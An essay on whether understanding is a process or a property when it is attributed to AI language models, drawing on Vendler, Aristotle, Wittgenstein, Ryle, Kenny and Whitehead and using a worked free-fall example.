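# Is Understanding a Process or a Property? The Dispute over Attributing Understanding to AI Systems

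## What is in dispute when someone says an AI system has understanding?

People often say things like "this chatbot understands algebra" or complain that a translation program does not understand irony. A statement of the form "system S understands target T" is an attribution of understanding, and philosophers disagree about which attributions are true and what would make them true. Understanding might be a lasting feature of the system, or it might be something that goes on while the system is at work, perhaps between it and the people using it. Process philosophers, who hold that processes are basic and that stable things are patterns in them, suspect that people look for something a machine could hold because "understanding" is a noun. Their opponents include functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, and representationalists, who look for inner structures that stand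 for the thing understood. Both reply that a lasting capacity explains why a system keeps getting things right.

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Suppose a student asks one why a dropped stone falls four times as far in two seconds as in one. The reply is that the stone keeps gaining speed, so its average speed over two seconds is double its average over one, and it travels for twice as long. The student then asks how far the stone falls in three seconds. The answer is about 44 metres, ignoring air resistance, which is nine times the 4.9 metres it falls in the first second. When the student asks about the Moon, the answer is that the pattern is the same but every distance is about a sixth as large, because gravity there is about a sixth as strong.

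Suppose a model explains free fall to a student. People may dispute whether the model understands free fall and, if it does, what kind of fact that is. It could be a fact about the model that is true before the student types anything and remains true after the student logs off. It could also be a fact about the conversation, during which an explanation takes shape and the student follows it.

Most of the public argument has been about whether models understand at all. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers. It asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Models have improved enormously since then, but better scores alone do not seem to be ending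 the argument. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) notes that models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and still describes what such performance reveals about their cognition as highly disputed.

An example about falling objects helps to explain why. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of real measurements and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula leaves out air friction and the measurements do not. A "Dr Benchmark" concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding. A "Dr Decode" prefers EQUATION, whose internal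 structure captures how time and distance depend on each other. The two scientists agree on every test result. They differ over whether a score is part of what understanding is, or only evidence for it. (A new test with times missing from the table would favour EQUATION, so even someone who cares only about performance need not side with Dr Benchmark.)

Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding into model-based ones, which concern what is inside a system, and ability-based ones, which concern what it can do. Either kind may add requirements about the system's history or subjective experience. This distinction is useful, but it leaves largely open whether understanding is a process or a property. Dr Decode points to a formula that EQUATION contains even while the computer is off. Dr Benchmark also points to something that lasts, if he means a general ability and not one afternoon's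 results. A process philosopher would say that both overlook the computation itself, since a stored formula does nothing until a machine runs it, and a column of correct numbers is the result of a run.

Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether talk of understanding in language models is "simply a category error", meaning that the models may be the wrong kind of thing to understand anything. Process philosophers allege an error about understanding itself. If they are right, people also make this error when they talk about each other.

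### Properties, processes and the words in between

A property is a way something is. Sugar is soluble, a road is wet, and a woman is taller than her brother. Being taller than someone is a relational property, which depends on two people and isn't a part of either. So someone can call understanding a property without claiming that there is an ingredient or organ of understanding.

A process is something that goes on over time, such as a conversation, a thunderstorm or the baking of a loaf. It has earlier and later stages, and it can stop halfway.

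Two further terms, "standing state" and "occurrence", describe how mental life relates to time. A standing state lasts even while it is not being used. Someone who knows French, for example, still knows it while asleep. An occurrence happens at a particular time, as when someone who has stared at a proof all morning suddenly sees how it works. We can sensibly ask at what minute that happened, but it makes little sense to ask during which minutes of the night the sleeper knew French.

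Finally, a disposition is a property of tending to do something in certain conditions. A fragile glass, for example, tends to break when struck, and it is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it.

These categories overlap. A disposition is a kind of property, and being in a standing state also means being a certain way for a while. Processes and occurrences are both things that happen. The main divide is between how things are and what happens. On a property view, an attribution of understanding is true because of how the system is, including how it tends to behave and how it relates to other things, whereas on a process view it is true because of what is going on.

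The two sides disagree about whether the word "understanding" refers to a process or a property, and about which of the two explains the other. Both sides can accept that processes and properties exist. A storm, for example, is a process that has the property of being violent, and a glass's fragility is a property that shows itself in an event, the shattering.

### What lasts and what passes in a language model

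A language model has both processes and properties that might count as understanding. It works on tokens, which are short strings of characters. Keller and Eisenmann describe how a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number. The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers that roughly encodes what the token might mean. A series of processing layers adjusts these lists based on the surrounding text. The list for "bat" may start with features of both animals and sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.

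One run of the model is called a forward pass, and the temporary numbers computed during it are called activations. After each pass, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an explanation of a hundred words takes more than a hundred passes. The model's context is the text it is working from at a given moment, including the conversation so far.

A model's weights determine whether it is good at physics or useless at it. "Neural networks have numbers inside them; we call them weights," the computer scientist Stratos Idreos says in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*. The weights start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous quantity of text, and a procedure adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that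 human raters prefer.

After training, a model's weights usually stay fixed, which is why Chen and colleagues call a trained system "frozen". The literary scholar Hayles writes in *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)* that a trained model can therefore remember only the text in its context, and loses even that when the session ends. Some products seem to remember a user from week to week, commonly by saving notes and inserting them into the context of the next conversation, which doesn't change the weights. Developers can retrain a model, but that is a separate operation from using it.

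When the student has finished asking about falling stones, the weights are the same as they were at the start, while the context has grown from one question to perhaps a page. The model has also computed thousands of temporary sets of activations. Software often keeps some of them for a while to save time, but it could recompute them from the weights and the text. The answer about the Moon depended on weights shaped by a great deal of writing about physics, a context that established which pattern "the same" referred to, and a computation that used both.

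Strictly, a model's weights are the physical basis of a disposition, because they are why the model tends to answer questions about free fall correctly. They seem like the place to look for a standing state because they persist. A forward pass is a short process, and a conversation between the model and a student is a longer one.

The two sides disagree about whether the same model understands free fall when nobody is using it. A property theorist can say it does, just as the sleeper knows French. A process theorist will say that nothing is going on that could be understanding, and that the attribution is at best shorthand for what would happen if someone asked. The property theorist replies that what would happen if someone asked is a disposition, and dispositions are properties. The process theorist answers that a disposition to understand is no more understanding than flammability is fire.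 Both can accept every technical detail in the paragraphs above, so these details do not settle the dispute.

Researchers who test models often take a side in this dispute without saying so. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher interviewed by the Harvard Gazette, judges understanding by whether a model reliably shows a world model, meaning a stable yet flexible framework that lets it reason in unfamiliar conditions. A stable framework has to persist from one question to the next, so this test treats understanding as a property.

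### Four positions

Someone can hold that understanding is a process, or that it is a property, and still either attribute it to AI systems or deny that they have it. Philosophers and scientists have defended all four of these positions, or come close enough to show that each can be held.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) treats understanding as a property that AI systems can have. On his account, a system understands a feature of a target when it contains an adequate internal model of that feature. The model must track real regularities, connect to the target through stable linking principles and support reliable prediction. For the falling stone, the language model would need to have internal quantities that vary together as distance and time do, link those quantities dependably to metres and seconds, and give correct answers as a result. Freeborn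 thinks current systems often meet this standard, though he calls their understanding "fractured" because it does little to unify what it covers.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) also judges understanding by what a system is like, and denies that running a program is ever enough. He uses his Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese handles Chinese symbols by rule, to argue that a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's. On this view, a machine that only runs a program lacks a property, although a very different one from Freeborn's internal model.

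On the process side, Hayles defines cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". She argues that language models qualify, and that they understand the human world from the outside, roughly as humans understand hummingbirds. Her definition covers cognition in general, so reading it as a process view of understanding is a small inference. Birhane and McGann (2024) reach the opposite conclusion using enactive theory, which ties cognition to the activity of living beings. They argue that inflated claims about what models can do with language depend on the mistaken assumption that a language is a complete thing that data could capture.

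| | AI systems have some understanding | AI systems lack it |
|---|---|---|
| **Property view** | Freeborn: they often contain adequate internal models | Searle: running a program does not supply the brain's causal powers |
| **Process view** | Hayles: they carry out a process of interpretation | Birhane and McGann: language is an activity that they do not take part in as people do |

The same theory of the process can lead to opposite conclusions about whether an AI system understands. Enactive theorists use *sense-making* to mean a living being's activity of treating its surroundings as good or bad for its own continued existence, and they have generally taken it to require a living body. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* starts from the same tradition but concludes that the competence of language models obliges enactive theorists to recognise a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker.

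Showing that understanding is a process is not enough to prove that AI systems lack it. Language models also run processes, so a critic must still say which process counts as understanding and why the models' processes don't qualify. Likewise, a defender who shows that understanding is a property must still identify that property and show that AI systems have it.

Relational accounts hold that understanding depends on a system's relations to others, to a practice or to a world. They do not need their own row in the table, because something relational can be either a property, such as being someone's sister, or a process, such as arguing with her. Some of these writers would question the table itself, on the ground that "understanding" need not mean the same thing wherever people use it. In *On Travelling Concepts*, for instance, Stokhof (2025) treats "understanding", as applied to generative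 AI, as a concept that has moved from one setting to another.

### Understanding and consciousness

None of these positions, as stated, requires a language model to have conscious experience. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding needs consciousness. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees the two drawn to scale, as a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. Some philosophers think that the ability to imagine such things consciously is essential to understanding, or at least to one kind of it. Searle's later work ties understanding closely to consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, those who reject the link can hold that a program might produce understanding without consciousness, and that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without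 understanding any language. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Understanding without Consciousness*, argue that the link is an unwarranted assumption because the structure of meaning is distinct from the experience of it.

From here on, "understanding" will imply nothing about experience, except where an author connects the two. Including experience in the definition would prejudge the dispute. Experiences happen at particular times, so anyone who defines understanding as involving experience is already partly committed to saying that understanding does too.

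## Does "understand" name a process, a state or an ability?

English speakers use verbs for processes differently from verbs for states, mostly without noticing. How they use "understand" is therefore some evidence of what they mean when they say that a person or a machine understands something.

In 1957 the philosopher Zeno Vendler sorted verbs into four classes by how they relate to time. *Verbs, Times and Objects*, published sixty years later, explains them as follows. Activities, such as walking, go on for a while and have no built-in end point. Accomplishments, such as writing a letter, do have one, and someone who stops halfway hasn't written the letter. Achievements, such as noticing a stranger, happen at an instant. States, such as knowing the answer, last for a time but do not unfold as a walk does.

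Vendler's main test was whether a verb can answer "What are you doing?" You can answer "I am walking" but not "I am knowing". Two more tests use phrases about time. Filip's *Lexical Aspect* gives the examples "John swam for an hour" and "John recovered in an hour". "For an hour" measures how long something lasted, while "in an hour" gives the time within which something reached its end. The table applies all three tests to the four classes and then to two uses of "understand".

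| | "She is ...ing" | "for an hour" or "for years" | "in an hour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity: walk | yes | yes | no |
| Accomplishment: write a letter | yes | odd | yes |
| Achievement: notice a stranger | no | no | yes, counting the wait beforehand |
| State: know the answer | no | yes | only if it means "find out" |
| "She understands calculus" | no | yes | only if it means "come to understand" |
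| "She suddenly understood" | no | no | yes, counting the wait beforehand |

In "she understands calculus", "understand" behaves like a state verb. "She is understanding calculus" is not a natural answer to "What is she doing?", even if she has understood it for years. Adverbs give the same result. Pinkal and Thater (2010), in *Lexical Semantics II*, observe that John can run carefully but can't carefully know the answer. Carefully understanding calculus is just as strange. "She suddenly understood", however, reports an achievement, which happens at a particular moment. She might have understood at ten past eleven, after staring at the page for an hour.

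There are exceptions. A student may say "I'm understanding more of the lectures now", which is good English and reports that her understanding is growing. Filip notes that verbs often shift class like this, in ways that are predictable from context. It is therefore safer to classify uses of a verb than the verb itself, as Vendler did with "see". The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had said that seeing, like winning, takes no time. Vendler agreed about seeing in the sense of spotting, but pointed out that someone can also see a man for as long as the man is in the courtroom. *Verbs, Times and Objects* concludes that it is a mistake to look for a single temporal category for perception, and the same seems true of understanding.

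Neither use of "understand" in the table is a process verb, but English has related verbs that are. People can follow an explanation, work through a proof or puzzle over a diagram for an hour. When a student talks with a language model about falling stones, these verbs describe what the student is doing, and a process theorist may well think they describe the important part. But someone can follow an explanation attentively for an hour and still not understand it, so English speakers do not use "follow" and "understand" for the same thing.

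### A mathematician asleep

Filip explains that a statement about a state can be true at a single moment, because a state doesn't require anything to change. A mathematician who has understood calculus since she left school understood it at three o'clock this morning, when she was asleep. If "she understands calculus" reported an occurrence, it would have been false at three and true again when she sat down to work, and her understanding would come and go several times a day.

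As far as anyone can tell, the sleeping mathematician differs from sleeping people who never learned calculus in how training has left her brain connected, which is a state of her brain. One might object that her brain is still active during sleep, but much of that activity also occurs in theirs.

A better objection is that some process verbs also apply to people who are asleep. "She runs" can be true of a sleeping woman because it means that she runs regularly, and "she understands calculus" may likewise sum up a series of episodes. Pinkal and Thater's examples count against this, because in their account "John runs" reports a habit but "John knows the answer" does not, and "understand" behaves like "know". English can also describe a single episode of the runner's habit ("she is running"), but it has no matching description for an episode of understanding calculus. Understanding doesn't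 require a habit either, since someone who grasped the chain rule yesterday understands it this morning even if she hasn't used it since.

So the sentence does not report an occurrence. But a process theorist can still say that past episodes and the prospect of more make it true.

### Aristotle on having knowledge and using it

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguished changes that aim at an end from activities that are complete at every moment. Someone building a house has not yet built it, and someone learning has not yet learnt. But someone who is seeing has already seen, and Aristotle adds that we "are understanding and have understood" at the same time.

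This looks like support for the process view, since it treats understanding as something we are engaged in. The support is weaker than it looks. An activity that is complete at every moment has no halfway point, unlike the baking of a loaf. Aristotle puts learning, not understanding, alongside building. If an explanation gradually takes shape in a conversation and the student gradually catches on, he would call that learning. (The Greek verb, *phronein*, can also mean thinking sensibly, so it is not an exact match for "understand" in "she understands calculus".)

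The tense test also gives awkward results. Polansky (1982), in *Aristotle's Demarcation of the Senses of Energeia in Metaphysics IX,6*, describes a listener halfway through a symphony, who is hearing the symphony but can't yet say that he has heard it, even though hearing was supposed to be complete at every moment. Someone out walking with no destination has already walked, although Aristotle lists walking among the incomplete changes. Polansky answers that Aristotle was distinguishing kinds of action and used the tenses only to illustrate the difference. That may be right about Aristotle, but the symphony is still a problem for applying the idea to understanding, because a reader halfway through a long proof has understood the first few steps but not yet the theorem.

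Scholars also disagree about how far to rely on the passage. Burnyeat argues in *Kinēsis vs. energeia* (2022) that it is probably authentic but was not written for the place where editors print it, and that nobody should read its distinction into Aristotle's other works. *Being as Activity* replies that his arguments fail and that the passage is indispensable where it stands.

Aristotle draws a more useful distinction in *De Anima*, his work on the soul, between having knowledge and exercising it. He compares sleep to having knowledge without exercising it. He also describes three kinds of knower. Any human being is a knower in the weak sense of belonging to a kind that can learn. A person who has learned grammar is a knower because he can think about it whenever he wishes, if nothing external prevents him. A person who is thinking at this moment that this letter is an A is a knower in the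 strictest sense. Learning changes a person, but Aristotle says that using what one has already learned is either no alteration at all or a different kind of alteration, just as a builder isn't altered whenever he builds.

A language model fits most of this scheme well. A network with random weights can learn grammar, a trained model has learned it even while idle, and a running model is using it. Running the model leaves its weights unchanged, so, like Aristotle's builder, it isn't altered by using what it has learned. But the model does not fit the phrase "whenever he wishes". Aristotle says that people can think about what they know at will, but can perceive something only when it is present. A model stays idle until a person or program sends it text, so in that respect it is more like Aristotle's perceiver than his thinker.

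### Wittgenstein's number series

Vendler's category of achievements and everyday experience both suggest that understanding can arrive in an instant. Wittgenstein found this puzzling in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). We seem to grasp a word's meaning in a flash, but we use the word over years, and he asked how anything present in a moment could fit all of that use.

He imagines one person, A, writing down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another, B, looks for the rule. Suddenly B exclaims that he can go on. What happened at that moment? Perhaps B had been trying out formulas. After 19 he tried

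aₙ = n² + n − 1

where n is the number's place in the series. For the fourth place this gives 16 + 4 − 1 = 19. For the fifth it gives 29, which A then wrote, and so B expects 41 next. Or perhaps B never thought of a formula. He noticed that the gaps between the numbers are 4, 6, 8 and 10, added 12 to 29, and also got 41. Or he simply recognised the series, as most people would recognise 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. Or he said nothing and wrote the next number, with at most a feeling that it was easy, which Wittgenstein likens to a quick, light intake of breath.

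None of these events is the understanding. The formula could occur to B without his understanding anything, for example if he remembered it from a classroom wall and didn't know what n stood for. He could also understand without the formula, as he does when he looks at the gaps. And he could have the feeling of ease but then confidently write the wrong number, such as 40.

Wittgenstein makes two objections to the idea that the real process of understanding lies hidden behind these events. Even if we found something that happened every time, he asks, "why should that be the understanding?" And the process could hardly have been hidden from B, who said that he understood *because* he understood. Wittgenstein advises, "Just for once, don't think of understanding as a 'mental process' at all!" In his view, the circumstances in which the formula occurred to B entitle him to say that he can go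 on. B has presumably learned algebra, used formulas before and continued other series correctly.

Wittgenstein is just as critical of the idea that understanding is an inner state that produces correct answers, so he doesn't simply support the property view. He suspects that someone who has this idea is thinking of something like a formula from which the series follows. But people can apply a formula in more than one way. A pupil might take n to start again from 1 after every fifth term, and so write 1 after 29. We could give him a second rule for applying the formula, but he could misapply that too. Wittgenstein therefore insists that what a pupil does with the formula remains a criterion of whether he understands it. The pupil must be right often, not once in a hundred attempts, but no particular number of correct terms settles the matter.

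He also compares understanding with things we readily call mental states. A person can be in pain uninterruptedly since yesterday. She can also have understood a word since yesterday, but it sounds wrong to say she has understood it "uninterruptedly". We can ask when her pains got less, but it is hard to make sense of asking when she stopped understanding the word. He then asks when someone can play chess. If she can play only while making a move, then her ability lasts a few seconds and a game lasts much longer, which he finds odd.

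The state might still be a state of the brain. Wittgenstein grants that people who call knowing the alphabet a state of mind are thinking of an apparatus that explains what a person does. He objects that such a state would need two separate criteria, the structure of the apparatus and its effects. Teachers judge whether children know the alphabet by the effects alone.

A representationalist can fairly reply that people identified water by its look and taste long before anyone knew it was H₂O. Teachers may likewise recognise understanding by its effects even if it consists in an inner structure. If researchers found a structure that explained all of B's correct answers, that would be a fairly good reason to call it his understanding. Wittgenstein's point about two criteria is still useful, because the criteria can give different results. For language models, scientists can examine the apparatus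 and the effects separately. The imaginary Dr Decode and Dr Benchmark, who disagreed about falling objects, each adopted one criterion and ignored the other.

So Wittgenstein does not clearly support either side. He accepts that some processes are characteristic of understanding, but denies that they are understanding itself. He is willing to say that understanding a word is a state, but immediately asks whether it is a mental state. His readers also disagree about what his work implies for machines. *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence* (Penco, 2024) describes two groups. The first uses his work to argue against AI. Hubert Dreyfus, for example, argued that nobody could program a "form of life", Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared activities in which language has its place. The second group finds his work congenial to AI, partly because he attacked the idea that thinking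 is a hidden process behind speech. Some of its members suggest that machines could come to have a place in our form of life. Penco sides with the second group, but warns against equating artificial and human intelligence too readily.

### Abilities and what lies behind them

Wittgenstein says that the grammar of "know" is closely related to that of "can" and "is able to", and also to that of "understand". Ryle had developed a similar idea in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and *Ryle on motives and dispositions* (2014) reports that he regarded dispositional concepts as central to understanding the mind. For Ryle, having a disposition means being liable to act in certain ways under certain conditions, not being in some inner state or undergoing a change. On this account, the mathematician asleep at three in the morning is disposed to say 2x if someone wakes her and asks for the derivative of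 x².

Ryle recognised that some dispositions can be shown in many different ways. A glass shows its fragility in more or less one way, but a person can show that they understand free fall by doing a calculation, drawing a sketch, correcting someone else's mistake or laughing at a cartoon character who hangs in mid-air before dropping. This makes Ryle's account much less crude than the view that understanding is giving the right answer.

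Ryle's "if" statements do leave a gap. Suppose two people are asleep, and only one would say 2x if woken. Surely something about them is different even while they sleep. Ryle's statements describe the difference in what they would do but do not explain it. Anthony Kenny, a philosopher who drew on both Wittgenstein and Aristotle, filled the gap by distinguishing between an ability, its exercise and its vehicle. In *Concepts, Brains, and Behaviour* (2010), he describes a vehicle as the underlying actuality that accounts for the exercises of an ability. He regards the brain as the main vehicle of the human mind, but thinks it is as wrong to identify the mind with the brain as to identify it with behaviour.

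A door key illustrates the distinction. The key has the ability to open a certain door. It exercises that ability when someone turns it in the lock, and the vehicle of the ability is the key's shape. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses the ability but keeps its shape, so the ability can't be the shape. It can't be the turning either, since the key has the ability even while it is in a drawer.

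In a trained language model, the ability would be that of answering questions about free fall, extending the answers to new cases and noticing mistakes. Its exercise is the run of forward passes that produces a particular explanation, and its vehicle is the weights. As with the key, the same weights can come with or without the ability. If an engineer pairs them with the wrong table for turning text into tokens, the model will produce gibberish even though the weights haven't changed.

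This clears up part of the argument about whether a model understands anything when nobody is using it. Someone who says "its understanding is in the weights" has confused an ability with its vehicle. The claim that "there is no understanding until it runs" confuses the ability with its exercise. A process theorist can avoid this second mistake, but must explain why "understanding" should refer only to the exercise when ordinary speakers don't restrict it that way.

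Kenny's distinction between an ability and its vehicle does not show that a model has the ability to understand. Abilities have possessors, and the weights are only a vehicle, so anyone who attributes understanding to AI still has to say what possesses it. Kenny (2013) describes the human intellect as a capacity of the living human being, and nothing in a data centre obviously corresponds to such a being. But the distinction still applies to machines, whether or not they have intellects, because even a key has the ability to open a lock.

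Whether understanding counts as an ability depends on how broadly the word "ability" is used. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speaking a French sentence is an action, but understanding one typically isn't. On its narrow definition, which ties abilities to action, the power to understand French is therefore not an ability. Anyone who calls understanding an ability, as Stokhof does in his work on AI, has to use the word broadly enough to cover powers whose exercise isn't an action. The example also helps the process theorist a little. When a French speaker overhears a remark in French on a train, she understands it immediately, whether she wants to or not, and it seems natural to call this occurrence understanding. The property theorist will say that she is exercising her lasting power to understand French, which may be true, but exercising that power is still an occurrence.

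Philosophers disagree even about the simpler case of knowing a fact. Longworth (2025), in *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*, asks whether factual knowledge is a capacity or something like a state, event or activity. If it is a capacity, he adds, there must be something it most fundamentally enables a person to do.

### How far grammar can settle the matter

This evidence from verbs is primarily about English. Filip warns that tests developed for English may not work in other languages, and that even in English the full range of tests produces overlapping clusters of verbs rather than four separate classes. But she also reports some consensus that the underlying classes may be universal, so the results are probably not peculiar to English.

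Drawing conclusions about the world from facts about verbs takes a further step. *Aspectual Classes and Aspectual Composition* observes that Vendler uses linguistic criteria to classify kinds of situation in the world as we perceive it. *Verbs, Times and Objects* takes the step as an explicit assumption and studies "temporal reality itself" through the way people conceive of time.

A process philosopher can object that the grammar of states also fits processes, so it can't show that understanding is not a process. A candle flame is a process in which wax vapour burns and fresh vapour replaces it, yet people describe the flame as steady, yellow and two centimetres high, and all of these descriptions pass the tests for states. The process philosopher may also argue that grammar contributes to the bias, because speakers of a language that attaches lasting descriptions to lasting subjects tend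 to find lasting conditions wherever they look, and then treat the way they speak as evidence that those conditions exist.

The charge of bias has some merit, and the property theorist's vocabulary carries a similar risk, since, as Helen Steward has argued, talk of "states" can suggest particular items inside a person. But grammar can also favor the process view. "Understanding" has the same ending as "running" and "raining", and a careless reader could take it for a process on that ground alone. In using the flame example, the process philosopher also concedes that "the flame is steady" truly describes how the flame is, and adds only that a process makes it so. The same reasoning would allow that the mathematician understands calculus while she sleeps, and the process philosopher would still have to say which process makes that true.

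The case of the mathematician doesn't depend on the grammar of verbs. When she wakes up, she can differentiate x² without relearning calculus, and her neighbour, who never studied it, can't. That difference between them lasted all night, and speakers of any language would have to explain it.

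## When does talk of having understanding turn a process into a thing?

A process philosopher can accept that the sleeping mathematician differs from her neighbour all night, and still object when people say that she *has* an understanding of calculus, much as she has a bicycle. Philosophers call this mistake reification, which means treating an abstraction or a process as a concrete thing. A process philosopher can make the same objection to someone who says that a language model has an understanding of free fall.

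1. All that anyone observes is a series of episodes, in each of which the model answers a question.
2. People give a name, "understanding", to what the successful episodes have in common.
3. They then treat the name as standing for an item that the model holds between episodes.
4. They explain the episodes by the item, for example by saying that the model got the Moon question right because of its understanding of free fall.
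5. They have no evidence for the item except the episodes.
6. So the explanation is empty, and what people call the model's understanding is really a process that they have turned into a thing.

Critics of intelligence testing have made a similar complaint about IQ. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and once this pattern has a name, it is easy to start explaining a child's school results by the amount of intelligence in her head.

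The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If the premises are all true, nobody has good reason to believe in the item, but the episodes might share one or more dispositions rather than a process.

### Whitehead, Ryle and Steward

The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave the best-known diagnosis of this kind of error in *Science and the Modern World* (1925), where he was discussing seventeenth-century physics rather than minds. Physicists of the time pictured matter as having what he calls simple location, meaning that one can say where and when a piece of matter is without mentioning any other place or time. They also pictured it as fully itself at every instant, so the passing of time makes no difference to what it is. This picture worked very well for calculation, but it also led people to conclude that colours, sounds and smells belong only to the mind, which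 leaves nature "a dull affair, soundless, scentless, colourless". Whitehead found that unbelievable and blamed "the accidental error of mistaking the abstract for the concrete", which he named the fallacy of misplaced concreteness. He later built a metaphysics in which processes are basic, but one can accept the diagnosis without accepting the metaphysics.

Whitehead also finds the fallacy of misplaced concreteness in the ideas of substance and quality, the habit of thinking of the world as objects that have characteristics. This habit covers a model that has understanding as well as a hard blue ball, and Whitehead grants that we could not think straight in daily life without such ideas. He asks how concretely we are thinking when we use them. The process philosopher Griffin, in *Matter, Consciousness, and the Fallacy of Misplaced Concreteness*, describes the fallacy as assuming that an abstraction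 from a concrete reality is the whole of it. On that reading, someone who says "the model understands free fall" commits the fallacy only if she thinks she has fully described how the model answers.

It isn't obvious that dispositions have the problem of simple location. When we say that a model is disposed to answer correctly, we are already referring to other times, when someone asks it a question.

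Ryle's charge in *The Concept of Mind* was the category mistake. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges and the library and then asks to see the University, as though it were one more building. The Philosophers' Magazine gives a simpler example, a child who reads "Danger – keep away!" on a sign and asks what sort of animal a danger is. On Ryle's view, anyone who takes intelligence to be something apart from a person's abilities and dispositions makes the same mistake. (The mistake doesn't make its object unreal. The University can still expel people, and the child should still keep away.)

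Ryle offers process philosophers little support, because he mostly objected to treating dispositions as processes. One of his examples is a clown who trips and tumbles on purpose. The audience applauds the clown's skill, and philosophers who wonder where the skill is tend to imagine a second, hidden performance inside his head. Ryle answers that the skill is a disposition, not a happening of any kind. Someone who insists that understanding must be something going on may be making the same mistake as those philosophers. *Ryle's Behaviorism* (Place, 1999) counts Ryle's label for this kind of error, "category mistake", among his failures, but counts his analysis of dispositions in terms of "if" statements among his achievements.

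Steward (1997), in *The Ontology of Mind*, brings the charge against an idea in recent theories of mind, the token state. A token is a particular instance of a type, so the word "banana" contains three tokens of the letter *a*. Events are particulars too. A car crash happens at a certain junction, lasts two seconds and may have features that no witness noticed. Many philosophers of mind assume that states are also particulars. On this view, a woman's belief that it is raining is an item in her, which might be identical with an item in her brain and might cause further items. Steward argues that this assumption is a serious mistake and that philosophers should give up token states. She thinks they would then also have to give up the way functionalists conceive of causal roles.

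If Steward is right, premise 3, that people treat understanding as an item, describes an error that trained philosophers make. But someone can reject token states and still accept that people are in states, for example that the woman believes it is raining. Steward also holds that states are fundamentally different from events, so her view doesn't support replacing the state of understanding with an event. Property theorists would lose a picture of *how* understanding explains an answer, in which it acts on the answer as one part of a clock pushes another. Steward offers a different account of such explanations that doesn't treat states as parts.

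### Mallory's use of Wittgenstein

The philosopher Fintan Mallory has made a related argument about language models. According to Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), Mallory's 2023 essay on Wittgenstein takes an anti-foundationalist position, rejects meaning as "an inner or reified entity", and criticises the use of understanding to explain people's linguistic performance. Together, these ideas are supposed to show how a model can produce coherent language without human-like understanding.

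One way to fill in the reasoning is to start from the claim that meanings are not inner items. If so, people don't produce coherent sentences by consulting them, and a model's coherence is no sign that it has any. The view that a fluent model must either grasp meanings as a person does or be a clever fake follows from the natural assumption that a fluent speaker has meanings behind her words and that her grasp of them produces the right words.

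This blocks the inference from fluent text to human-like understanding. It also blocks the popular opposite inference, that models can't understand because there is nothing behind their words. Both inferences rely on the same picture of understanding. Mallory does not seem to reject inner structure as such, since one of his abstracts on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, describes a paper arguing that language models contain more than one kind of vehicle of representation.

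Fenoglio himself accuses people of a different category mistake, that of projecting onto machines properties that exist only within human communicative practice. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), which is about consciousness, lists "grammatical reification" among the ways in which people move from a system that plays the part of a conscious subject to the conclusion that such a subject exists. Both complaints are about attributing something to a machine, not about the nature of what is attributed, so they could be correct even if understanding in people is a property.

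### How much is wrong with the noun?

People who allege reification may mean only that the noun "understanding" is misleading. Or they may mean that explanations that use it are empty or, more ambitiously, that no such lasting thing exists. Each complaint is easier to assess in simpler cases: the solubility of sugar, a whirlpool and a person's fluency in French.

Saying that sugar has solubility is harmless because nobody takes solubility for an ingredient of the sugar. The noun "whirlpool" is a little more misleading, since it might suggest an object that could be removed from the moving water. People also talk about French as though it were a possession, something they can pick up, keep or lose.

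A simple check is to replace the noun with a verb. "Sugar has solubility" becomes "sugar dissolves in water", "there is a whirlpool in the strait" becomes "the water in the strait is swirling", and "she has fluent French" becomes "she speaks French fluently". Similarly, "the model has an understanding of free fall" becomes "the model understands free fall". The meaning stays much the same in each case. A claim like "most of the understanding is in the ninth layer" can't be rewritten this way, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

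A misleading noun therefore doesn't make an attribution false, but it can still do harm. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) distinguishes the harmless flexibility of ordinary words from cases where people exploit it, deliberately or just foreseeably, for rhetorical, financial or ideological gain. A company might advertise a program that "understands" its customers, let them take the word in its human sense, and claim it meant a technical sense when somebody complains.

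Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, also treats the problem as one about words, and describes his project as concerned with their misuse "rather than metaphysics". He points out that a large language model, in the strict sense, is just a function that predicts the next token. The word "belief" is ordinarily used for living, active humans and other animals, and he thinks that applying it to something so passive takes it too far from that use.

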